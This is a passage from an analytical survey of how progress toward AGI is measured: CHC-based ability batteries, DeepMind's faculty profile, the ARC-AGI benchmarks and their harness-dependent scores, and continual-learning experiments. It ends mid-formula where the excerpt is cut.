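The total is an average, so, like the average in the earlier example of ten components, it hides which part is weak. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a stricter way to combine the ten scores. It writes each score *s* as a fraction of full marks, raises it to a power *p*, averages the ten results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean (the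 tenth root of the product of the scores), and at *p* = −1 the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull close to zero. The final score is the formula's average value as *p* runs from −1 to 1.

He used an earlier version of GPT-5's results, which added up to 58%. The right-hand column below shows his formula applied to the system with nine perfect abilities.

| Power *p* | GPT-5 | Nine perfect abilities, one at zero |
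|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 58% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 81% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 16% | 25% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's final score | 24% | about 38% |

These figures can depend heavily on how zeros are treated. A geometric mean is zero if any score in it is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. Replacing them with one hundredth would raise the 25% in the table to 63% for the same system. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, but percentages from unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

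How useful the system would be depends on whether the job needs long-term storage, so neither 90% nor 38% measures its usefulness. The 90% is reasonable as a count of how many of the listed abilities the system has, but it misleads if people read it as the share of the work already done. The points don't measure difficulty, so the last ten could take longer than the first ninety.

The weights are also a choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also takes its categories from the CHC theory, but gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement, so a perfect mind with no body would score 100% on the battery and 50% under this scheme. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts it as a strength that the AGI definition rests on a theory its authors can't simply rewrite, but objects that they still had to decide how to adapt the human tests, what to allow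 as memory, and how to add up the scores.

### Bad reasoning or bad eyesight?

Each puzzle in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic intelligence test, is a grid of patterns with one missing, and the person must work out the rule and pick the missing pattern. The battery uses this test for four of its ten reasoning points, two with the puzzles shown as pictures and two with the same puzzles described in words. In each format, a model gets no points if it does worse than the median person, one if it beats the median, and two if it reaches the 90th percentile. GPT-5 got two of the four points.

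Khoja and Hiscott report that models did worse than most people when given the pictures. When given the descriptions, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The rules to discover were the same both times, so Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models reason well enough and that their main weakness is vision. This is in effect the repair test from the previous section, with vision as the suspected part.

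However, the description may do more than make up for a model's poor vision. Someone who writes "a black triangle pointing left" has already decided that colour, shape and direction matter and that line thickness doesn't. Choosing the relevant features is part of solving the puzzle, as it was for Brooks's programmer who told a planning program what people do with chairs. A fairer test would list every line and its coordinates and leave the model to find the triangle. If models still did well, the case that poor vision explains their failures would be much stronger.

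The second piece of evidence comes from an engineer who enlarged ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic. The models' performance dropped sharply, whereas a person would hardly notice the difference. This suggests that something other than reasoning caused the drop. But a bigger puzzle is also a longer input, so the problem could be working memory rather than perception.

If poor perception is the cause, it lowers several of the battery's scores at once. GPT-5 lost two points on discovering rules, three on visual working memory, and five on perceiving, scanning and reasoning about images. Poor perception could therefore account for up to ten points, as many as GPT-5 lost for having no long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities depend on each other and that many of their tasks need several at once. For example, a model that can't answer a question about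 a film may have failed to see, hear or remember the scene.

### How much work is left

Khoja and Hiscott also estimated whether closing each gap would take routine research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, or a "paradigm shift" on the scale of the pretrained transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

They consider nearly every gap routine. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, against 88.9% for people. On MindCube, a test of remembering where things are in a space, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. They think hearing lags mostly because the large companies have given it low priority, since Sesame AI, a small startup, had better voice models than those companies. Continual learning is the only gap they expect to need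 a standard breakthrough, and they put nothing in the third group. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. Such a model would need at least half the points for memory storage, even with full marks everywhere else.

This sorting is most convincing where scores were already rising. The score for long-term storage stayed at zero, so there is no trend to extend, and the paper does call it the most uncertain gap. For intuitive physics, the paper predicts that routine work will bring significant improvement, because general progress tends to lift many abilities at once. That may be right, but it is a guess, since the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible.

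### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, sets out a different list of ten faculties, based on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as intelligence testing. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition means knowing and monitoring one's own thinking, such as noticing that one has never heard of Napoleon's South African campaign. Executive functions include planning and holding back an unsuitable response. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but the paper recommends measuring it alongside everything else.

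Their protocol has three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no developer can have trained on them, and an outside party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, evaluators work out what percentage of those people the system beats. The ten percentages form its profile.

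Results are reported as a profile with no total score, so a system can't make up for a lack of memory with skill in mathematics. The authors write that a system above the median in all ten faculties matches at least half of the human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2 to the power of 10) would be below the median in all of them. Human abilities are related, so the real number would be higher, but most people would still do better in at least one faculty than a system that was only just above the median in each.

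The two frameworks also disagree about what to test. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools for the memory tests, while Burnell and colleagues want to test the complete system, including its built-in tools. Burnell and colleagues admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, and compare it to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. An agent that writes itself notes could therefore score zero for long-term storage on the first framework and do well at memory on the second. The second result is more useful for judging whether an agent can do a job, and the first for finding out whether the model itself lacks a component.

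So far the DeepMind framework is mostly a plan. Its published profiles show three hypothetical systems, and its authors found large gaps in the available tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. To fill those gaps, Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. It offered $200,000 in prizes, took entries from 17 March to 16 April 2026 and was due to announce its results on 1 June. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), by an entrant, explains that the contest was needed because existing tests often can't distinguish solving a new problem from recalling a similar one. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, one of the winners describes entering two tests with a partner, one of metacognition and one of executive functions. The second won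 a track prize.

A prize for a good test doesn't show what current models lack, and the published scores are getting old. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used figures from the 2025 battery. The newest model tested in that battery was GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the figures can't show which of GPT-5's weaknesses GPT-6 Astra still has.

### Do abilities go together in machines?

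The main objection to both frameworks is that they use a classification of human abilities. Factor analysis groups tests by how people differ from one another. A psychologist can give someone a few short tests and infer a lot about their other abilities, because related abilities usually occur together in people. Machines may combine abilities quite differently, and a test battery designed for humans can then give misleading results.

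A test battery modelled on human abilities can indicate a gap that a model doesn't have. A low score on picture puzzles usually means poor reasoning in a person, but if Khoja and Hiscott are right, it mostly means poor visual perception in a model. In that case, anyone who had tested the model only with pictures would have wrongly reported that it couldn't reason.

Such a battery can also miss a gap in an AI system's abilities. Factor analysis detects only abilities in which people differ, so it misses anything that every healthy adult does equally well. For example, adults who are proofreading a letter know that a sentence in it isn't an order to them. No intelligence test checks this, yet a language model can mistake such a sentence for an instruction. Human tests also seldom repeat a question, because a person who has answered an everyday question correctly once will normally do so again.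 In November 2026 Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of 544 prompts that checks whether models get simple questions right every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept the objection. They note that how well people reason about new problems predicts their results on other tests, but this need not hold for AI. They therefore treat the matrix puzzles as a measure of that one skill, and they weight every ability equally because nobody knows which matter most in a machine. They also test many narrow abilities directly instead of inferring them from a few. This is a fair answer to the worry about invented gaps, at least where the tests use both pictures and words, but it doesn't help with abilities missing from the list.

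In the DeepMind reply, Burnell and colleagues go further, saying that some human abilities may not matter for machines, that machines will probably have others that people lack, and that their list is a starting point. They have already added text perception for machines, because language models receive text directly as tokens, while people take it in through their eyes or fingertips. This item would cover the models' trouble with spelling. They also concede that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work. Until then, a low score for attention, for example, is a reason to look for a particular kind of failure in use, but not evidence that one will occur.

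There is some evidence that AI models' abilities are correlated. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and co-authors, who found that models' scores on many different tests rise with the amount of computing used in pretraining. But such correlations can't reveal an ability that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term storage, which the battery includes only because people have it, so comparing the two models would show no variation in that ability.

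## Tests in environments the system has never seen

A developer can raise most scores on a test battery by training a model on similar tasks. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, roughly how little experience a system needs to become good at something new. He proposed measuring this efficiency, which training on similar tasks cannot easily improve. If one player needs fifty games to reach a certain standard at an unfamiliar board game and another needs five million, a test of skill rates them equally, but Chollet's measure rates the first player far higher.

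A task can only measure how a system handles the unfamiliar if nobody has prepared the system for it. Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI-1, therefore gives every puzzle its own rule. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet set up with Mike Knoop, has since released two more versions. The foundation's paper on the latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI.

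### One puzzle and one game

A small puzzle of this kind appears in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The solver sees three pairs of grids, before and after, and then a new "before" grid. In the one below, G is green, Y is yellow and x is a third colour:

```
. . G . .
G G G . .
. . . . .
. . . Y x
. . . x x
```

The pairs show that the green shape turns by an angle that depends on the yellow cell's position in the small block. If yellow in the top-left corner means a quarter turn clockwise, the correct answer has the green bar upright, with the extra square to the right of its bottom end. The solver has to get every cell of the grid right.

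ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games that come with no instructions. On each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move, such as pressing a direction key or clicking a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

The game labelled ls20 begins with a small maze. A few key presses show the player which object it controls and where the walls are. Stepping on a switch can change an icon on the other side of the screen, and the player has to notice the change and work out how it relates to winning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that a person needs about ten moves for the first level. A program that picks moves at random wins that level one time in 355. Later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones, so the player has to explore, build a model of how the game works,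 decide what to aim for and plan the moves.

### Counting moves

A finished level scores (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the human number of moves and *a* is the system's. If *h* is 10, a system that takes 10 moves scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human count, so 4% is about the least that a finished level can score. It also caps the score at 115% for systems that use fewer moves than people. Squaring the ratio penalizes systems that try everything until something works. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score.

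Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. A system that matches people on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth gets 10/15, or 67%. If it also needs twice the human number of moves on level four, it earns only a quarter of that level's credit, and its score falls to (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted it if at least two of them finished. The human count comes from someone near the middle of those who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the official logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The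 newsletter writer Alberto had written in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%. OpenAI's estimate is much more believable given the scoring rule, even though OpenAI had a motive to prefer a low figure.

### A repeated experiment

ARC Prize builds each version around tasks that people manage and current systems fail.

| Version | What the system has to do | Early score | Later score |
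|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find a new rule from a few examples | 20% (2020 contest winner) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combine several rules and steps | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Explore a game and discover its goal | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, as rescored) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, plain harness) |

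ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult the longest. Developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score stayed near 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). OpenAI's o3, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, then scored 87.5% using heavy computing, as Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI* reported. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that o3 cost $4,500 a puzzle and that another OpenAI model scored 90.5% a year later for under $12. ARC Prize concluded that models trained only to predict text could not handle truly new tasks, and that the missing part had been reasoning at the time of answering.

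ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but required longer reasoning, with a person needing about five minutes per puzzle instead of thirty seconds. When it came out, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 0% for plain language models and single digits for reasoning models. As far as outsiders can tell, the systems that passed 90% sixteen months later were simply better reasoning models.

Even before those scores, ARC Prize had concluded that AI systems still lacked people's ability to reason about things they know little about. Reasoning models did well in fields that their training had covered and where a program could check the answers exactly, such as coding. ARC-AGI-3 tests the missing ability by withholding both the rules and the goal.

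No model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. ARC Prize first compared models with the second-best of ten human players. In April it switched to a player near the middle, and Opus 4.6 took the lead with 0.50%. Over the next months GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, Opus 4.8 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, before Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and Astra 62.7% in September.

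The launch scores were low because the makers deliberately chose tasks that the models of the day failed. Neither a score of 0.50% nor the speed of the later rise in scores measures how far AI has progressed toward AGI.

The ARC-AGI series is quite good evidence that people can learn from incomplete systems. Each generation of models helped ARC Prize decide what to test next, and people could then watch the gap close. The series is much weaker evidence about which components were missing. For ARC-AGI-1, the addition can be identified as reasoning before answering, but nobody outside the companies can say what got models through ARC-AGI-2, or what separates Astra from the models that scored below 1% in March.

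### Did the models practise?

A puzzle is not really new to a model that has trained on thousands like it. ARC Prize believes this happened, by accident or on purpose, with the first two versions of its ARC-AGI test. While solving a puzzle given as bare numbers, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

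This shows that the model's training data included ARC material, which is unsurprising because many of the puzzles are public. It doesn't show how much that material raised the model's score. The more serious concern is that a developer could have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, millions of times over.

A program can score well on a test just by practicing on similar puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC data in a few hours on one chip. The network solved about 76% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. It is a good example of the narrow program that Goertzel and Wigmore feared would outscore an unfinished general system.

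The foundation keeps 110 of ARC-AGI-3's 135 games hidden, and made them harder than the public ones and different in how they work. This prevents systems from memorising the hidden games, but not from training on games of the same general type. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on the genre. Witness is one person's test and can't show what data Anthropic used, but it is the right sort of check, and whether training on the genre contributed to the results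 is also a question for Astra.

### One model, two scores

Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which lets the model keep its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
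| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra thinking makes a big difference in the Standard column, apart from the odd result for no reasoning, and almost none in the other column. This is probably because Astra has to keep working out the game again on the standard harness. OpenAI described this problem in July, when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor scores. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept a record of its moves with brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

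A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the window holds at most 42 frames. One level of the game vc33 takes about 50 moves at human speed, so even an efficient player's first moves would no longer fit in the window by the end of the level.

When OpenAI turned on both retained reasoning and summarising for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output. OpenAI published only the combined effect, and ARC Prize's adapter also changes both things at once. In the row for no reasoning effort, the score still rose by 61.5 points, even though a model that does no private reasoning should have little of it to keep. The summaries may therefore account for much of the gain, or the no-reasoning setting may not switch off all reasoning. Two more runs, each with only one of the changes, would have helped to separate their effects.

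Another puzzling result in the same row is that Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps, without a separate place to reason, it wrote out its reasoning in its reply, which the harness does carry over to the next move. Comparing the notes from the two settings would test this guess.

The two columns come from the same weights, so the 36-point difference between them at maximum effort depends on what the harness preserves. With the Standard harness held fixed, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra raised the score by 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%, and that improvement comes from the model. People who compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixed the two effects. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this.

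The 36 points can be interpreted in two ways. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to manage with the plain harness, and Astra often can't. OpenAI responds that it trains and sells its models with their reasoning kept, so the plain harness removes something they normally have. The human testers also kept their train of thought between moves. The adapter's score is better evidence of whether Astra can figure out an unfamiliar game, while the Standard score is more useful for showing a weakness in memory that the adapter hides. Neither score measures continual learning, because no game requires the player to remember an earlier one.

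Chollet has accepted part of OpenAI's complaint. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report them along with the cost.

A special harness can greatly raise a system's score. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game TR87 without one and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both ways. ARC Prize says the harness's builders had worked with three other games, so the example shows that the harness carried over to one new game and not to the other. It doesn't support ARC Prize's broader conclusion that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. High scores on the public games mean little in any case, since ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on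 them by replaying human moves.

### Bigger grids, worse answers

The engineer mentioned in the previous section, known as anokas, describes his experiment with enlarged ARC-AGI puzzles in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*. In December 2024, he tested o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, on puzzles in which he had doubled every row and column, so that each cell became a block of four but the logic stayed the same. Of 39 puzzles the model had solved at the first try, it solved only 8 in the enlarged form. People's success on ARC puzzles, by contrast, hardly depends on grid size.

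Some of that drop would have happened anyway. o1-mini had solved 57 puzzles in an earlier test, then failed 18 of them on a second attempt with nothing changed, which left the 39 used here. At that rate, it would have solved about 27 of the 39 on a third unchanged attempt, still far more than the 8 it did solve.

The model receives the grid as a line of digits, so two cells that touch vertically may be sixty tokens apart. Enlarging the grid pushes them further apart and makes the answer four times as long. anokas saw that o3 sometimes had the right idea but skipped a row when writing out the result. His experiment shows that something other than finding the rule limits the score, but not whether it is reading the grid or writing it.

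Wang and colleagues tried to separate perception from reasoning on three simpler sets of visual puzzles. A model first described each picture in words without seeing the others, so the descriptions couldn't give away the rule. A model then attempted the puzzle with these descriptions added, and did significantly better than with the pictures alone. The researchers also read through the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of the failures to perception. But they assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and perception comes before reasoning. If a model misread a picture and would also have missed the rule, they counted only the perception failure, so better perception would probably fix fewer than 80% of the failures.

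Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20, an ARC-AGI-3 game, in different forms. The model failed after 200 to 300 moves when the level was shown as digits. It finished in 12 to 24 moves with a picture, and in 6 when it could also write code. He ran each version once, so the exact numbers mean little, but the difference is unlikely to be luck. His other test is less convincing. On a harder level, the model failed with screenshots alone but succeeded in 6 moves after he told it what the objects did and how the game worked. He attributes the original failure to perception, but working out how the game works is most of the task in ARC-AGI-3.

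ARC Prize had drawn the opposite conclusion from the Duke result, that the format of the frames was not what held models back. But the Duke harness let the model run code on past frames, so the code may have handled some of the perception. Astra's results are better evidence for ARC Prize's conclusion. According to OpenAI's July post, models receive the frames of ARC-AGI-3 only as text. If Astra's runs used the same format, it won nearly every game from digits alone. Perception may have been a bottleneck for o1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only a temporary one.

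### After saturation

Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, said in OpenAI's launch announcement that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That claim applies only to the benchmark. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill a human can acquire, and the games test a small part of that. They have fixed rules and definite goals, they avoid language and cultural knowledge, and a person can finish one in about twenty minutes.

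The score also measures efficiency only in moves. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games if it played each one once. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The score also doesn't count the experience that went into training. A system could match people in moves and still need far more of other resources, such as money and training experience, so the result answers Chollet's question about efficient learning only for moves.

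Astra's two scores still stood on 28 October 2026, when EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) repeated them. Small systems score far lower. ARC Prize's public contest limits entrants to openly available models, one graphics card, no internet connection and nine hours to play a whole set of hidden games. In November, Banwait reported a score of 16.53 in the contest, compared with 1.21 for the winner of its first milestone.

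ARC Prize's September post gave no design or date for its planned tests of open-ended innovation and self-improvement. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) already refers to an ARC-AGI-4 for open-ended innovation. Such a test would need a new kind of scoring. ARC-AGI-3 can count moves because every level ends when the player wins, but open-ended invention has no such endpoint.

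## Experiments on learning after training has ended

Astra can master an unfamiliar game, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether playing today would help it play better next week. Continual learning researchers test this by giving a system a series of related tasks and checking whether the early ones help with the later ones. In most of these experiments the weights stay fixed, so the system can only keep what it learns in its context window or its notes. A few experiments also train the weights between tasks, which can cause catastrophic forgetting, an old problem in which learning new tasks makes a system worse at earlier ones.

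### Two tasks, one set of weights

Suppose a café uses a tiny network to predict how many minutes an order will take. The network has one weight for coffee and one for a sandwich, both starting at 0, and it predicts the time by adding the weights of the items ordered.

The first task is an order of coffee and a sandwich, which takes 10 minutes. Training splits the correction equally, so each weight becomes 5. The second task is coffee alone, which takes 1 minute. Training lowers the coffee weight to 1 and leaves the sandwich weight at 5, because the order had no sandwich. The network now predicts the time for coffee correctly, but its prediction for coffee and a sandwich has fallen from 10 minutes to 6.

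Weights of 1 and 9 would have been right for both orders, so the network could have handled both tasks. It went wrong because the second lesson contained no information about the first. This is a small example of catastrophic forgetting. Researchers described the effect in 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), and it still affects language models, in which each weight contributes to many abilities.

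*Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) lists three common remedies, and the café can illustrate each of them:

- Replay mixes old examples in with the new ones. If the café keeps alternating between the two orders, the prediction for coffee and a sandwich goes from 6 to 8, then 9, then 9.5, while coffee alone stays at 1.
- Regularization penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In the extreme case, the café locks the coffee weight at 5. The combined order stays right, but the network can never learn how long a coffee takes.
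- Distillation trains the network to keep giving its own earlier answers while it learns new ones, which preserves its earlier mistakes as well.

Locking the weight gives the network perfect stability, meaning it keeps what it has learned, but no plasticity, meaning it can't learn anything new. No setting between these extremes is right for every case. If the café buys a slower coffee machine, the network should forget the old coffee time and keep everything else it has learned.

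Brains seem to keep new memories from overwriting old ones partly by using two systems that learn at different speeds. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, so one memory doesn't overwrite another. The neocortex changes its connections gradually, more like an artificial network. A current agent's notes are something like the fast store and its weights are something like the slow one, but nothing normally transfers knowledge from the notes to the weights.

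### What developers use instead

A longer context window keeps the exact wording of everything that happened, but only until the session ends. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. Retrieval lasts longer because the harness stores documents or past conversations in a database. When a new question arrives, the harness searches the database and puts the results in the context window. This works well for a customer's address, but less well for a lesson that nobody would think to search for, such as that this customer's complaints usually turn out to be about delivery.

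With written notes, the model itself selects what to keep. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ways of doing this across ten models, and every method scored higher than the same harness without memory. But adding a separate memory system to the harness's own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

A lesson that is correct for one kind of task can be harmful for another. In the code-repair experiment of *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), instructions that agents learned from one family of tasks did damage when applied to other families. Filing the instructions by family and retrieving only the relevant ones raised the average score from 0.713 to 0.816. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu (2026) found that some ways of organising notes helped a lot with new tasks but also caused severe forgetting. The trade-off between learning new tasks and retaining old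 ones can therefore occur even when the weights never change.

Periodic retraining is the only common substitute that puts new knowledge into the weights. Developers train the model on a mix of new and old data, a form of replay, and release the updated version, which is slow and expensive. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones on top. In the café example, LoRA would add a third weight of −4 that applies only to coffee without a sandwich, which makes both predictions right. According to Transformer, LoRA suits small updates but not large changes of skill.

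*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) argues that the software around models already does part of what continual learning would do, but by a different mechanism. That seems right, and an employer will not care about the mechanism if the agent improves with practice. But the argument leaves open how much of it the software does.

### Measuring what experience adds

A high score late in a series of jobs may only show that the model was good to begin with. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs every system twice, once keeping its history from job to job and once starting afresh each time. It measures the gain from experience as the difference in reward between the two runs.

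In one of an experiment's six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The designers gave the tables and columns obscure names and stored electronics prices in whole cents but all other prices in dollars. An agent that works this out early can answer later questions with fewer queries, and its reward is the share of the query budget it saves. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

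An agent with no history might need 12 of its 15 queries, for a reward of 0.2, while the same agent with its history needs 6, for a reward of 0.6. The raw gain is 0.4. Asawa and colleagues divide this by the room for improvement, which is 0.8 if the highest possible reward is 1, so the normalized gain is 50%. A stronger agent that needs 6 queries with or without its history also gets a reward of 0.6, but its gain is zero.

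The other tasks include mapping radio channels that go silent for long stretches, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. Averaged over all six, the gains were modest:

| What carries over between jobs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history, in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Notes the model writes for itself | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
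| Memories that software extracts and retrieves (Mem0) | not tested | 20.2% | not tested |
| A playbook updated after each job (ACE) | not tested | 8.6% | not tested |
| The history in a coding agent, which summarises it as it grows | 23.9% | 14.6% | not tested |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. This holds for Sonnet, but GPT-5.4 did as well with Mem0 as with the full history, and Gemini did slightly better with notes. The numbers are also noisy. Snorkel AI's online leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, lists a 15.6% gain for GPT-5.4 with notes, twice the figure in the paper. It is safer to conclude that no memory system clearly beat keeping the full history, even though GPT-5.4 with ACE cost more than three times as much to run.

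The averages hide large differences between tasks. The best system learned a good deal about furniture sales and radio channels, but almost nothing from poker, a series of repairs to one codebase, or medical studies of patient survival. In the medical task, it seemed misled by chance correlations. In general, agents formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback, gave too much weight to the most recent jobs, or kept using information that was no longer true after the environment changed.

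The researchers also split the gain into stability, measured on the first job after each change in the environment, when only older knowledge can help, and plasticity, measured on the jobs that followed. Sonnet with notes was the most stable, while systems that kept the whole history adapted fastest. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so it mostly relearned each new version of the environment.

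An experiment like this can detect learning only if the early jobs contain something useful for the later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two kinds of task series. The controlled series guaranteed that a later task could reuse part of an earlier solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working, while the naive series did not. A controlled series might, for example, have an agent write code for reading dates and later work on a calendar program that needs the same code.

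The controlled series distinguished good memory designs from bad ones more clearly than the naive series, which barely separated them. On naive series and on new tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse. A finding that memory doesn't help may therefore reflect a badly chosen series of tasks. The controlled series may instead overstate how much memory helps, because in real work last month's solution won't necessarily be useful again.

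### Practice without improvement

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve when they played Earthborne Rangers, an obscure, mostly card-based game, up to 30 times. The models had the rulebook, and Epoch AI encouraged them to take notes and told them that only the final fifth of the games would count. Newer models did better than those of a year earlier, but they were already ahead in the first game.

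The models also practised badly. A player builds a deck of 24 cards before each game, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. A sensible player would spend the practice games trying different decks, but the models mostly kept to a few types. Mastering the game can take a person dozens of plays, so ten games are too few to expect mastery, though some improvement would be normal.

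Other experiments did find improvement. In *EdgeBench* (2026), researchers at ByteDance gave five models 12 hours in each of 134 environments. The average score after *t* hours closely followed the curve

S(*t*) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / *t*)^β),

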